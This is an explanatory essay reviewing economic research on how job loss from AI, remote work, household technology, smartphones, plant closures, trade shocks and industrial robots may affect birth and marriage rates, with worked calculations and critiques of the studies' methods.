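In a survey of people in 38 countries, researchers added up the children respondents had and planned to have. When both partners worked from home at least one day a week, the total was 0.32 children per woman higher than when neither did, after accounting for differences such as age and education. In the United States the gap was 0.47.

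Working from home one day a week seems to be enough. In a March 2026 version of the paper, the researchers found no sign that people who did so more often had more children. Even one day at home makes it easier to take a child to the dentist or wait for a plumber.

Working from home may not be the reason these couples have more children, though. Parents may look for remote jobs because they already have children. The economist Emily Oster warns that people who choose remote work may differ from others in ways that no statistical adjustment fully captures. For example, a couple who care more about family life than promotion might choose both a remote job and a third child.

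The researchers' estimates fell sharply when they used a method less open to this problem. In the March version, they compared people in the survey and estimated that the growth of remote work since the pandemic had led to at least 200,000 extra American births in 2024. Comparing occupations with more and less remote work gave a similarly large effect, but some occupations may always have attracted people who want larger families. In the later version, they followed changes within occupations and states and estimated 68,000 extra births, which is about 1.9% of all American births that year, or roughly 0.03 children per woman.

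Even the lower figure could be too high. Many of the people whose jobs moved home after the pandemic are graduates, and their birth rates may have risen for other reasons. Stephanie Murray, who writes the newsletter *Family Stuff*, points to a 2024 study of British households that complicates the link between remote work and births. But an experiment in Singapore, cited by Davis and colleagues, found that flexible working made young, unmarried people want more children. The researchers decided which working arrangements each person considered, so people's own choice of job could not explain the result. The experiment measured only people's plans, though, and these often change.

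Remote work might not make up for births lost when young people can't find jobs. In separate research on the United States, Lu, Zang and Musick found that remote work mainly led people who were already parents to have another child, whereas a shortage of first jobs would mostly delay first births.

AI could make remote work either more or less common. Adserà expects it to strengthen the trend toward working from home. AI could let people finish tasks at odd hours, with less need to be in the office at the same time as their colleagues. But most remote jobs are done on a computer, and AI can do much of that work. If firms replace remote staff with AI, a larger share of the remaining jobs will be in places such as hospitals and building sites, where people have to be present.

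If the link between remote work and births also holds in reverse, fewer remote jobs would mean fewer births. A woman whose remote job disappears would lose both her flexibility and her pay.

Remote work alone could not bring fertility back to replacement level. In the March version, Davis and colleagues calculated that if remote work became as common everywhere as it is in the United States, Britain and Canada, fertility would rise by 0.057 children per woman in Japan and 0.033 in South Korea. This assumes that the survey differences were entirely due to remote work. Both gains are less than 5%, and the later, lower estimate for the United States suggests that even these may be too large.

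### Housework and the baby boom

The 65 AI researchers in the survey that Adserà cites estimated, on average, that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on 17 household tasks. At the rates given earlier for housework (44%) and care (28%), parents who spend 25 hours a week on housework and 20 on childcare would save 11 hours of housework and 5.6 hours of childcare.

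In Yango's formula, if each child took 28% less of a parent's time, *κ* would fall by 28% and the number of children would rise by 39%. People in the model always devote the same total time to children, so they use every hour they save to have more of them. Real parents might instead spend that time on the children they already have. In the United States, more educated parents tend to spend more time with each child, even though their time is worth more at work.

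Parents would also have to trust a machine with their children. Care robots exist, but most are for older people. Adserà mentions Paro, from Japan, and Diaper-bot, from South Korea. She leaves open whether parents would accept anything similar for a child.

Washing machines and other household appliances saved a great deal of housework in the twentieth century, and economists disagree about whether they led to more births. In *The Baby Boom and Baby Bust* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke argued that appliances helped cause the baby boom after the Second World War. In their model, rising wages gradually lower fertility because parents' time becomes more valuable. New household technology then reduces the time it takes to raise children, and for a while this outweighs the effect of higher wages.

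Martha Bailey and William Collins tested the idea in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?* (2011) and found little support for it. Household technology was already improving quickly before 1940, while fertility was falling. Between 1940 and 1960, American counties where electricity and appliances spread faster tended to have smaller increases in fertility. Women who had electricity as young adults also had fewer children.

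These comparisons don't rule out an effect, because the places that got appliances early may also have had more jobs for women. But the Amish, who strictly limit modern technology, had a baby boom at the same time as everyone else. Appliances can hardly have caused that boom, so something else must have been raising births, at least among the Amish.

Greenwood and other colleagues found that appliances also helped women move into paid work, which may have taken up much of the time saved. AI could save parents time at home while reducing the number of jobs. A mother with ten more free hours a week would then be less likely to spend them at work, but she might not have the income to raise another child.

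## The case that jobs are not what is driving birth rates down

American births usually fall when unemployment rises and recover when it falls. They fell in the Great Recession, which began in December 2007, but kept falling after jobs came back. The economist Caitlin Myers calls this "a baby-less recovery" in Smithsonian magazine's *Smartphones Might Be Playing a Role*. Something other than jobs may be responsible for a decline that continued through a decade of job growth, and AI could displace many workers without changing birth rates much.

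### Births and unemployment since 2007

From 1980 to 2007, the US birth rate was roughly 65 to 70 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. By 2020 it had fallen to 55.8. *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates since the Great Recession* (Kearney, Levine and Pardue, 2022) investigates the cause of the decline.

The recession could explain about half of the fall in US births between 2008 and 2011. Unemployment rose from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.6% in 2010. Based on how births had moved with unemployment across states, that rise would be expected to reduce births by 3.5%. Births actually fell by 7.2%.

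The same relationship gives a rough estimate of how AI might affect births. Each extra percentage point of unemployment goes with about 0.7% fewer births, so the 0.2-point rise that Ahn and Carollo attribute to AI would lower births by 0.14%, or about 0.002 children per woman. Even a 10-point rise would lower fertility by only about 0.11 children per woman, compared with the actual fall of 0.55 since 2007. But these estimates are based on ordinary unemployment, and a permanent loss of work might have a stronger effect.

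Kearney and colleagues then examined ten economic and policy factors in each state from 2001 to 2019, including unemployment, welfare benefits, the minimum wage and abortion restrictions. They estimated how births responded to each factor and multiplied each estimate by the factor's average change between 2007 and 2018. Together, the ten factors explained 6.2% of the decline in the birth rate, or about 0.7 of the 10.8-point drop in births per 1,000 women.

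Births also did not fall more in states where rents, childcare spending, student debt or women's relative pay had risen more. These simple comparisons between states can't rule out an effect, but none of these factors changed abruptly around 2007, when births began to fall.

More than a third of the decline in birth rates between 2007 and 2019 came from teenagers, whose births have little to do with office careers. That part of the decline is nearly over, because at the 2025 rate, births at ages 15 to 19 add only 0.06 births per woman to total fertility. Any large fall from here will have to come from women aged 20 and over, whose plans depend more on work.

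If insecure work were driving the decline, births should also have fallen most among the women with the least secure jobs. The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels*, a reprinted research brief from the University of Notre Dame, compares women born in 1975–1979 with women born in 1990–1994. The average number of children by age 30 fell from 1.72 to 1.42 among women without a degree and from 0.84 to 0.58 among graduates. The comparison is imperfect because many more women now get degrees, so the graduate and non-graduate groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. Still, it is hard to find a group of women among whom births have not fallen.

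### Shifting priorities

In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025, revised January 2026), Kearney and Levine argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life, a change they call "shifting priorities". Becker's model includes incomes and prices, and Kearney and Levine add the social norms and the alternatives to parenthood that each generation encounters as it reaches adulthood. Two women with the same pay, rent and childcare costs might then have different numbers of children because they grew up 15 years apart.

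In Yango's formula, for example, if the weight people give to children dropped from 1 to 0.8, a worker without dividends would have 1.52 children instead of 1.77, regardless of wages.

Kearney and Levine see the shift as more than a change in taste. Young adults now give up more by becoming parents because travel is cheaper and entertainment at home is abundant, and AI companions may add to that entertainment. People also expect parents to spend more time and money on each child. *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of American adults said a career they enjoyed was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26% said the same of having children.

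The two economists compare generations because a recession or a price change affects women of every age in the same year. If such shocks fully explained the decline, births should dip and then recover. According to the American Economic Association, which highlighted a chart from the 2022 paper, women who reached adulthood in 1992, 1997 and 2002 had children at much the same pace, averaging one by age 25 and two by about 35. The decline began with those who reached adulthood in 2007.

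Kearney and Levine also doubt that the usual family policies can do much. Longer paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on completed fertility. They calculate that the United States would have to spend $280 billion on childcare to raise its fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.64. This is good evidence about the policies but weaker evidence about the cause of the decline, because a few months of paid leave would not give steady work to a woman who expects to spend ten years in temporary jobs.

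There is better evidence that norms can change births. Kearney and Levine cite a study in which workers had fewer children when their colleagues did, and others in which television programs lowered fertility. *Childhood Exposure to Joint Custody Reforms and Adult Family Formation* (Fernández-Kranz and Fontenay, 2026) describes an influence that begins in childhood. Between 1977 and 1990, most American states passed laws favoring joint custody after divorce. Women who had spent part of their childhood under such a law were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a child at home as adults, and men 2.4 points. The effect grew with years of exposure, and the laws made no meaningful difference to whether people worked. Something other than jobs must have changed these people's plans. However, the study shows only that this can happen, and custody laws are too old to explain a break in birth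 rates in 2007.

### What women want from fathers

The Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin also gives jobs a secondary role in *The Downside of Fertility* (2025). She attributes low fertility mainly to women's greater control over their own lives, combined with men's failure to change as quickly. A woman with a career loses much of its benefit if she has to do most of the childcare, so she needs some assurance that her partner will do his share, or in Goldin's terms, that he will be a "dad" and not a "dud". Without that assurance, she may wait too long to have children or decide against having them.

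Goldin thinks the mismatch is worst in economies that grew very fast. Women in them moved into education and better jobs within a generation, while men had more to gain from keeping their parents' division of housework. She accepts that worse job prospects for young men have also lowered births in Europe and the United States, but finds this cause less widespread across countries and over time.

Her account makes the effect of AI hard to predict. A man who loses his job has more time to look after a baby, but he may not use it that way, and many women may not want to depend on someone without a steady income.

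### Smartphones

If priorities changed around 2007, the iPhone may be one reason. It went on sale in June of that year, and until February 2011 Americans could use it only on AT&T's network. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of residents with 1,399 where it reached less than 10%.

Because the covered counties were richer and more urban, Myers and Hooper gave more weight to similar uncovered counties, judging similarity by population and voting patterns in one method and by earlier birth trends in another. In covered counties, births fell by an extra 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24, with mostly smaller effects among older women. They conclude that the iPhone explains 33% to 52% of the fall in the overall birth rate between 2007 and 2011. As a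 check, they looked at counties with coverage from Verizon or Sprint, which did not yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect on young women's births in 2008 and 2009.

The demographer Jenn Dowd (*Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, 2026) doubts that anyone can separate the iPhone's effect on births from the recession's. The housing crash hit hardest in cities, where AT&T had coverage. Myers and Hooper adjusted for unemployment, incomes and house prices, but their first method gave so much weight to a few unusual counties that its comparison group had an effective sample size of only 77 counties.

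The effect would also have to be very large. In 2011 only 12% to 13% of people aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone. Myers and Hooper calculate that their results would require birth rates to be 14% to 37% lower in any pairing where at least one person owned an iPhone. An effect that large is hard to believe, partly because the iPhone did not have Instagram until October 2010.

*The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), by two economists at the University of Cincinnati, covers a longer period and more countries. It finds that teenage births began to fall faster around 2007 in rich countries with very different economies, including Australia, which avoided the recession. Across 128 countries, the change followed the spread of mobile phones. The time American teenagers spent socializing in person fell from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019.

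To test whether fast mobile coverage lowers teenage birth rates, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) used the fact that mobile networks are harder to build on rugged land. They report in *Wide and Shallow* that an extra 10 percentage points of coverage made the fall in a county's teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 about 9.8 points larger. The method works only if rugged land did not affect teenage births in some other way, for instance through the kinds of jobs available.

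The same paper extends the argument to adults. In its model, people who spend less time together form weaker relationships, and so have fewer partners and children. When Hudson and Moscoso Boedo hold the relative price of phones at its 2007 level in the model, 43% of the fall in American fertility disappears. This estimate depends on the model being right, so it is less convincing than the evidence on teenagers.

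### Wanting children and being able to have them

If young people have other priorities, fewer of them should say they want children. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses a national survey to compare generations of women at the same age. The desire for children had fallen sharply, but only in Gen Z, the youngest generation in the survey.

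Gen Z's attitudes can't explain why births fell in the decade after 2007. By the usual definition, the oldest members of Gen Z were about ten that year, and most potential mothers over the following decade were millennials. Kearney and Levine could answer that a millennial might want a child and still put her career first. But a millennial who wants a child might also not have one because she doesn't feel secure enough.

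Besides a change in attitudes, Bradley and colleagues found that every generation since the baby boomers has reported more impaired fecundity, meaning a physical inability to conceive or to carry a pregnancy to a live birth. Some of the increase may come from women receiving diagnoses that earlier generations never got. A later paper, *Declining Birth Rates in the US* (Hotchkiss and Partey, 2026), cites research showing that most of the decline after 2007 was in unintended births.

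If the medical trend is real, job insecurity becomes more harmful, because more of the births that couples postpone will never happen.

### How insecurity could escape the statistics

The 6.2% figure is weaker evidence about jobs than it seems. Unemployment was lower in 2018 than in 2007, so multiplying its effect on births by its change over those years gives almost no change in births, or even a small rise. Suppose a woman left college in 2009, spent six years in temporary jobs and put off having children. The 2018 unemployment rate would not reflect any of this. The method also removes any change that all states shared in a given year. If work became less secure across the whole country, the method would not count the resulting fall in births as an effect of insecurity.

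Job conditions also don't easily explain the differences between generations. Women who reached adulthood in 2007 started their careers in the worst recession in decades, which could have lowered their births for years. But the women after them started work during the recovery, and their births fell even further behind those of earlier generations. Insecurity can explain this only if it outlasted the recession or had already changed what young people considered normal.

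Norms can make a small effect much larger. If insecure work directly reduced births by 4%, and each 1% fall among a person's friends lowered that person's own births by 0.5%, the first 4% would lead to another 2%, then 1%, and so on, until births were down by 8%. Someone who compared secure and insecure workers in the same town would miss much of this, because the secure workers would be having fewer children too.

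Kearney and Levine do not rule this out. As Myers and Hooper note, their list of events that may have changed priorities includes rising inequality and the loss of manufacturing as well as email and social media. In their 2026 brief, Kearney and Levine also allow that "large, persistent changes in prices and income" might affect young people's plans. In a study they cite there of a Brazilian lottery for housing credit, people who won in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won in their thirties, so financial security can evidently affect completed fertility if it comes early enough.

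North Dakota was the only state where birth rates rose between 2004–2008 and 2015–2019, and it had a fracking boom. This fits the idea that good jobs still affect birth rates, though one state is weak evidence.

This reply is flawed because it can explain almost anything. If job insecurity can lower births years later, and among people who have never experienced it, then no fall in births while the labor market is good could count against the reply.

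### Telling priorities and insecurity apart

The most informative test would be to give lasting job security to randomly chosen young adults. A government might, for example, hold a lottery for permanent posts among equally qualified applicants aged 23. If the winners had no more children by age 45 than the losers, job insecurity was probably not limiting how many children the losers had.

Even then, the winners would live among friends who were putting off children. A better test would compare them with people in towns where nearly every young adult had gained a secure job. If births rose in those towns but not among isolated winners, jobs would matter mainly through norms. If births rose in neither group, the argument that shifting priorities explain the decline would be much stronger.

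Researchers can partly test the role of priorities formed in childhood with existing records, using an approach like that of the custody study, which assigned people to the state where they were born. They could compare adults who grew up in the same place at the same time but began work in strong or weak local labor markets. If childhood priorities are decisive, the two groups should have similar numbers of children. This test requires that the groups ended up in different labor markets for reasons unrelated to their family plans, such as a factory opening after they had moved.

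Surveys could help distinguish the effect of job insecurity from a change in priorities if they asked the same people every year how many children they wanted and how many they expected to have. Someone who loses a secure job should at first expect fewer children but want as many as before. If priorities have changed, both numbers should fall together, including among people whose jobs are safe. The surveys need to track which number falls first because people who go long enough without the children they want may come to want fewer, and a single survey of Gen Z can't show whether that has already happened.

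## What layoffs and lost factory jobs did to births and marriages

People who lose their jobs tend to have fewer children than people who keep them, but the job loss may not be the reason. A woman who plans to have a baby soon may choose an undemanding job that is easy to lose, or a manager may single her out for dismissal. Economists therefore study workers whose whole workplace closes. A closure ends everyone's job regardless of performance or family plans, so it comes close to an experiment in which chance decides who loses work.

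Closures are an imperfect experiment, because small firms close more often than large ones and may employ different kinds of people. Researchers therefore check that the workers who lost their jobs and those they are compared with had similar earnings and numbers of children before the closure. Layoffs that affect only part of a workforce are less useful. In some Finnish industries, labor agreements required employers to dismiss people without children first, so the men who lost their jobs already had fewer children than the men who stayed.

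### When women lose their jobs

*Clash of Career and Family* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2008) studied Austrian women aged 18 to 35 whose employers closed between 1990 and 1998. Over the next three years, these women had 5% to 10% fewer births than similar women at firms that stayed open. The gap was 0.01 to 0.02 children per woman after three years and 0.02 to 0.04 after six, so the women were not catching up.

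The whole decline came from women in white-collar jobs. Births did not change among blue-collar women or among those in the lowest third of earnings. This is hard to explain with the simple budget model, in which a woman without a job gives up less pay by having a child.

The Austrian researchers suggest that losing a job can make having a child more expensive, because pay often rises fastest in the first years at a firm. Suppose a woman's pay rises by $3,000 a year for her first five years at a firm and by $500 a year after that. If having a baby delays her next raise by a year, it costs her $500 in her seventh year but $3,000 if she has just started at a new firm. She may also worry that nobody will hire her while she is pregnant or has a small child. Either concern is a reason to rebuild her career before having a child.

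In a follow-up, *Fertility and economic instability*, Del Bono, Winter-Ebmer and Weber (2014) asked whether births fell because of unemployment or because of the interrupted career. More than two-thirds of the white-collar women went from the closed firm to another job without claiming unemployment benefits. The rest were out of work for longer in some seasons, regions and industries than in others, for reasons unrelated to their family plans. Using these differences, the researchers found that unemployment did not lower births beyond the reduction caused by the closure itself, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest additional effect.

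Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2012), in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples’ Fertility Decisions*, followed Finnish couples for 11 years after closures in 1991–1993, when a severe recession raised unemployment from 3% to 17%. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, about four fewer children were born, or three in the published version (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2016). As in Austria, the effect was strongest among women with better prospects, here the highly educated.

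### When men lose their jobs

Finnish men's job losses had no clear effect on births, although they reduced family income more than women's did. Two years after a closure, men earned about €6,500 less a year than similar men who had kept their jobs, while women earned about €3,900 less. If lower income were the main reason for having fewer children, men's job losses should have reduced births more than women's.

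In the United States, by contrast, *Are Children Really Inferior Goods?* (Lindo, 2010) found that after a husband lost his job, couples had children sooner but fewer in total. According to Huttunen and Kellokumpu's summary of the results, births rose in the first years and fell between the third and eighth. By the eighth year the total was slightly lower, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero in the analysis that compared each couple with its own past.

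In Norway, the effect depended on whether the couple already had a child. Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli (2026), in *Job loss and births*, studied couples in which one partner's workplace closed between 2005 and 2014. When the woman's workplace closed, childless couples were 1.8 percentage points less likely to conceive within three years. That is a relative fall of about 5%, though the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. When the man's workplace closed, there was no effect on first births, but couples with one child were 2.0 points less likely to conceive a second. This decline was concentrated among couples with low and middle incomes.

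Adjusting for household income in the year of the closure barely changed either result. Norway's generous benefits replace much of the lost pay, so the researchers suspect that uncertainty about the future matters more. They also note that parental leave pay depends on recent work, so a woman who has lost her job may need to find another before she can afford to have a baby.

A father's job loss may also affect whether his children become parents. *Childhood Shocks and Fertility* (2026) covers the children of Finns who lost their jobs in the closures of 1991–93. Sons whose fathers lost their jobs were 1.7 percentage points less likely to have become parents by age 43. The sons' lower education, employment and earnings explained about half the difference. Daughters whose mothers lost their jobs had children earlier but did not have more children.

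### How many of the births never happen

In Norway, the effect of a woman's job loss on first births was strongest soon after the closure and faded over five years, which suggests that couples mostly postponed their first child. The effect of a man's job loss on second births lasted all five years.

In Finland, the gap in the number of children remained after 11 years. Huttunen and Kellokumpu describe this as a fall in completed fertility, but a woman who was 22 when her workplace closed was only 33 by then and could still have had more children. Their conclusion is probably still right, because the decline came from women who were over 27 when their workplace closed, and most of them were about 40 or older 11 years later. There was no significant effect for younger women.

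The results vary by country. Tyagi and colleagues cite a Danish study in which women's job losses slightly raised first births, and a study of Britain and Germany in which such losses lowered the chance of a birth by four percentage points. As further evidence that women's working conditions affect when couples have children, they cite a 2021 meta-analysis of research on unstable employment by Alderotti and colleagues.

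Even the lasting effects are small for a whole country. If one woman in ten lost her job to AI and these women had an average of 0.04 fewer children as a result, completed fertility would fall by only 0.004 children per woman. But closure studies compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them, so they miss anything that affects both groups, such as fear of further layoffs or a shortage of men with steady work. Studies of whole regions can detect these effects.

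### Comparing regions

A region's unemployment rate is a poor measure of an economic shock because people may be out of work for reasons that also affect family life. A shift-share design instead predicts the shock from the region's earlier mix of industries and what later happened to those industries elsewhere.

Suppose Chinese imports' share of the American market rises by 10 percentage points in furniture and 1 point in paper. Region A has 15% of its workers in furniture and 5% in paper, while Region B has 5% in furniture and 15% in paper. Both have the same share of factory workers, but their exposure is different:

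Region A: 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.55

Region B: 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.65

Suppose that yearly births per 1,000 women fall by 4.00 in Region A and 2.65 in Region B. Dividing Region A's extra fall of 1.35 by its extra exposure of 0.90 gives 1.5 fewer births per 1,000 women for each point of exposure. Subtracting one region's decline from the other's removes any decline they share, so the method cannot show whether imports also lowered births nationwide.

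In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) applied this method to 722 American local labor markets between 1990 and 2014. They used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to predict the growth in each industry's imports, because American factories failing for other reasons could also have raised imports.

They then split each region's exposure between men and women by their share of the jobs in each industry. If men held 80% of the jobs in both of Region A's industries, 1.24 of its 1.55 points would count as a shock to men's jobs and 0.31 as a shock to women's.

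### Men's factory jobs and women's factory jobs

The average region's exposure rose by about one point per decade. The table shows the effects of a one-point shock to all factory jobs, to men's alone, and to women's alone. All figures except births are in percentage points.

| Outcome | All factory jobs | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
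| Yearly births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.54 | −4.65 | +2.01 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +0.52* | +3.28 | −2.62 |
| Children living with a single parent who has no partner at home | +0.30 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Children living in poverty | +0.61 | +2.13 | −1.12* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

When men's jobs disappeared, marriages and births fell and a larger share of children grew up with a single parent, but marriages and births rose when women's jobs disappeared. The share of young women living with an unmarried partner also fell slightly after a shock to men's and women's jobs combined, so couples were not simply living together instead of marrying.

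Between 1990 and 2014, the share of young women who were married fell by 16.7 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that imports account for only 2.4 of those points.

The effect on births, however, seems too large to come only from people who lost work. A one-point shock left about 15 more of every 1,000 young men and 9 more of every 1,000 young women without a job. Every 1,000 women would have about 31 fewer children if the lower birth rate lasted throughout their 20s and 30s. At the Finnish rate of four fewer births per 100 women who lost their jobs, nine women losing work would account for less than half a birth.

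Some of the difference may be births that women only postponed, and the group of people without jobs changes from year to year. But many people who kept their jobs were probably affected too, through lower pay, worry about the future or difficulty finding a partner.

### The shortage of marriageable men

The sociologist William Julius Wilson had described such a process in poor Black neighborhoods of American cities. In his 1996 book, also called *When Work Disappears*, he argued that the loss of blue-collar jobs leaves fewer men with a secure income, so women have less to gain from marrying and more children grow up outside marriage.

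Autor and colleagues found that much of what he described was true of young Americans in general. As factory jobs disappeared, more men aged 18 to 25 were neither working nor studying, while women of the same age who lost work mostly went back to school. Young men's deaths from drugs and alcohol also rose compared with young women's. These deaths were too few to directly reduce the number of potential husbands by much, but they suggest that many other men had become less attractive partners.

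Gary Becker's theory of marriage explains the same result differently. He argued that couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialize in paid work and the other in work at home, and that they gain more when one earns much more than the other. On this theory, the problem is mainly that men's earnings have fallen compared with women's, whereas Wilson's explanation is mainly that men earn too little to support a family.

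Imports lowered men's earnings in both senses, so Autor and colleagues could not fully separate the two theories. Their results for women's jobs fit Becker's theory better, because marriages rose clearly when women lost factory work, even though men's factory employment rose only modestly.

### What happened when men's earnings rose

If William Julius Wilson is right, better jobs for men should lead to more marriages. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson tested this in American regions where fracking raised men's earnings. *When the Marriage Market Fails* (Shourian, 2025) reports that births rose among both married and unmarried women, but marriage rates did not. During an earlier coal boom, marriages and births within marriage had risen, while births outside marriage had fallen.

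Men's earnings therefore seem to matter for births even where they no longer lead to marriage. One possible reason for the difference is that by the time of the fracking boom, many couples no longer felt they had to marry before having a child. Job losses and job gains may also have unequal effects. Autor and colleagues leave open whether bringing back good jobs for men would reverse the fall in marriage.

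Shourian finds further support for Becker's emphasis on relative earnings. He uses a shift-share measure of women's potential wages relative to men's in each state between 1980 and 2010. When this measure rose by 10 percentage points, women had about 0.7 fewer children and delayed their first birth by more than three years.

The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. Women's actual wages rose from under 50% of men's to over 65% during those 30 years. If potential wages rose as much, women should have had about one child fewer, but American fertility was fairly stable. For the estimate to be right, some other change would have had to raise births by nearly as much. Shourian also cites a 2024 study by Cai and Winters, in which higher incomes reduced births among female graduates only modestly.

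### Why Danish women had more children

Chinese competition had the opposite effect on births in Denmark. In *Globalization, Gender, and the Family*, Keller and Utar (2018) studied about 10,000 textile and clothing workers after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Europe began removing its limits on Chinese exports. They compared workers whose employers had made products protected by those limits in 1999 with those whose employers had not.

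Births and parental leave rose by about a quarter among exposed unmarried women, who also became more likely to marry. Exposed married women were less likely to divorce. By 2007, exposed women had lost almost 85% of a year's pay in total, while men had no significant losses. Keller and Utar found similar patterns when they extended the analysis to the whole private sector.

Keller and Utar attribute the difference between men and women to the limited time women have to conceive. A woman who has to learn a new occupation may decide to have a baby first. In the published version (2022), they report that the response was strongest among women in their late thirties. Many of these births might never have happened if the women had waited until they were established in new careers.

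Age may help explain why Danish women had more children after a shock and Austrian women had fewer. The Austrian study included nobody over 35, so most of the women still had time to rebuild a career and have children later. But the Finnish study included women up to 40, and births fell among those over 27. Generous benefits can't fully explain the difference either. Keller and Utar argue that Danish benefits prevented the fall in marriage seen in the United States, but Finnish benefits were also generous, replacing about 60% of lost pay on average.

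Another possible explanation is that women's responses depend on whether they expect their old careers to remain available. An Austrian office worker whose employer closed could usually find similar work at another firm, so she had a reason to rebuild her career before having a baby. A Danish or American textile worker was in an industry that was shrinking everywhere. If she no longer expected to earn as much, she would lose less income by staying home with a child. No one appears to have tested this directly, and it does not easily explain Finland, where the recession made new jobs scarce but highly educated women still had fewer children.

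### How well these shocks match AI

The women whose births fell most after closures resemble the workers generative AI seems most likely to affect. Many were highly educated or worked in offices, in jobs where early experience leads to higher pay. The Austrian results suggest that if AI eliminates some of these jobs but leaves others to move into, women will put off having children while they start again. If whole professions shrink, women may have less reason to wait, as in the Danish textile industry, but their partners may be losing work at the same time.

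Births could rise or fall depending on how job losses are split between men and women. In the American import study, a shock to men's jobs lowered births by more than twice as much as an equal shock to women's jobs raised them. On those figures, births would stay the same if men's jobs made up about 30% of the shock, and fall if they made up more. AI seems to threaten women's jobs at least as much as men's, but probably not by enough to keep births from falling. This calculation assumes that women who lose office careers respond like women who lost factory jobs, which the Austrian evidence makes doubtful.

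Closure studies are a poor guide to the young people whom American firms never hired, because everyone studied already had a job. The Finnish and Norwegian studies also cover only people with partners, so the lack of an effect among younger Finnish women may not hold for single women looking for a first job.

Chinese imports hit some regions much harder than others, and industrial robots were also concentrated in certain regions, so people in the worst-affected places could look for work elsewhere. AI may reach office workers in most cities at about the same time, which would leave them fewer places to go and make the effect on births harder to measure. If Regions A and B both had an exposure of 1.55, births could fall sharply in both, but a shift-share comparison would find no effect because it relies on differences in exposure.

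## What industrial robots did to births and marriages

Industrial robots resemble AI more closely than Chinese imports do, because they took over work inside the same factories instead of moving it abroad. They also spread early enough for researchers to see what happened to families afterwards. In the official statistics, an industrial robot is a machine that works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding or painting. The world had about 0.6 million of them in 1993 and more than 4 million in 2023.

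### Measuring exposure to robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts the robots in each country and industry. The raw count can mislead, because a growing industry buys more machines of every kind without necessarily replacing anyone. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, use a measure that allows for this, which they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Let *M*₀ be the number of robots in an industry at the start, *M* the number later, *L*₀ the number of workers at the start, and *g* the growth in output since then:

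exposure = (*M* − *M*₀)/*L*₀ − *g* × *M*₀/*L*₀

Suppose an industry starts with 100 robots and 10,000 workers. Years later it has 400 robots, and its output has grown by 50%. It would have needed 50 of the 300 added robots just to keep up with its output, so its exposure is 250 robots per 10,000 initial workers. The formula uses the initial number of workers because layoffs would otherwise raise the figure even in an industry that bought no robots.

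Researchers who compare regions have mostly left out the adjustment for output. They use the shift-share design described earlier, but replace each industry's imports with its number of robots divided by its initial number of workers.

Robots are also not distributed at random. A carmaker may install them because sales are booming, which raises its workers' pay and may lead them to have more children. Anyone who simply compared births with robots would then mistake the effect of the boom for an effect of the robots. Researchers therefore use an instrument, something that changes how many robots an industry installs but should not affect families in any other way. The usual choice is the number of robots in the same industry abroad. When robots become cheaper or more capable, factories in many countries buy them, whereas a boom only in Sweden should have little effect on how many robots Finnish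 factories buy.

Matysiak and her colleagues used robot adoption in Finland as the instrument for robot adoption in Sweden, because Denmark's early robot data aren't broken down by industry. The method would fail if something other than robots affected the same industry in both countries, such as a worldwide slump in car sales.

### More births outside marriage in the United States

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found that robots changed who had children in the United States more than how many children were born. An earlier, longer version (2021) gives detailed estimates for 741 local labor markets between 2005 and 2016. The researchers used robots in nine European countries as their instrumental variable.

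They report the effect of a one standard deviation rise in exposure. Standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies, and here it equals 1.90 robots per 1,000 workers. That is a large shock, since the American average rose by only 1.1 over the whole period, from 1.3 to 2.4. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) uses a similar figure, two robots per 1,000 workers, to represent a rapid local shock that still has historical precedent.

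A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to industrial robots left the overall birth rate unchanged, but births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%. For every 1,000 women aged 16 to 50, that is about four fewer births a year within marriage and three more outside it. Each estimate has a standard error of about one birth, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors. The share of people who were divorced rose by 9%, and the share living with an unmarried partner rose by 10%. The share who were married fell by 1%, too little to distinguish from no change.

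If the effects are proportional to the increase in robots, the actual increase between 2005 and 2016 would have lowered births within marriage by about 7% and raised births outside marriage by about 9%.

The estimated effect of robots on overall births is zero, but the estimate is imprecise. Women in the sample had about 59 births per 1,000 women a year, and the estimate has a standard error of about two births per 1,000. Robots could therefore have lowered or raised births by up to about 7% without the researchers detecting it.

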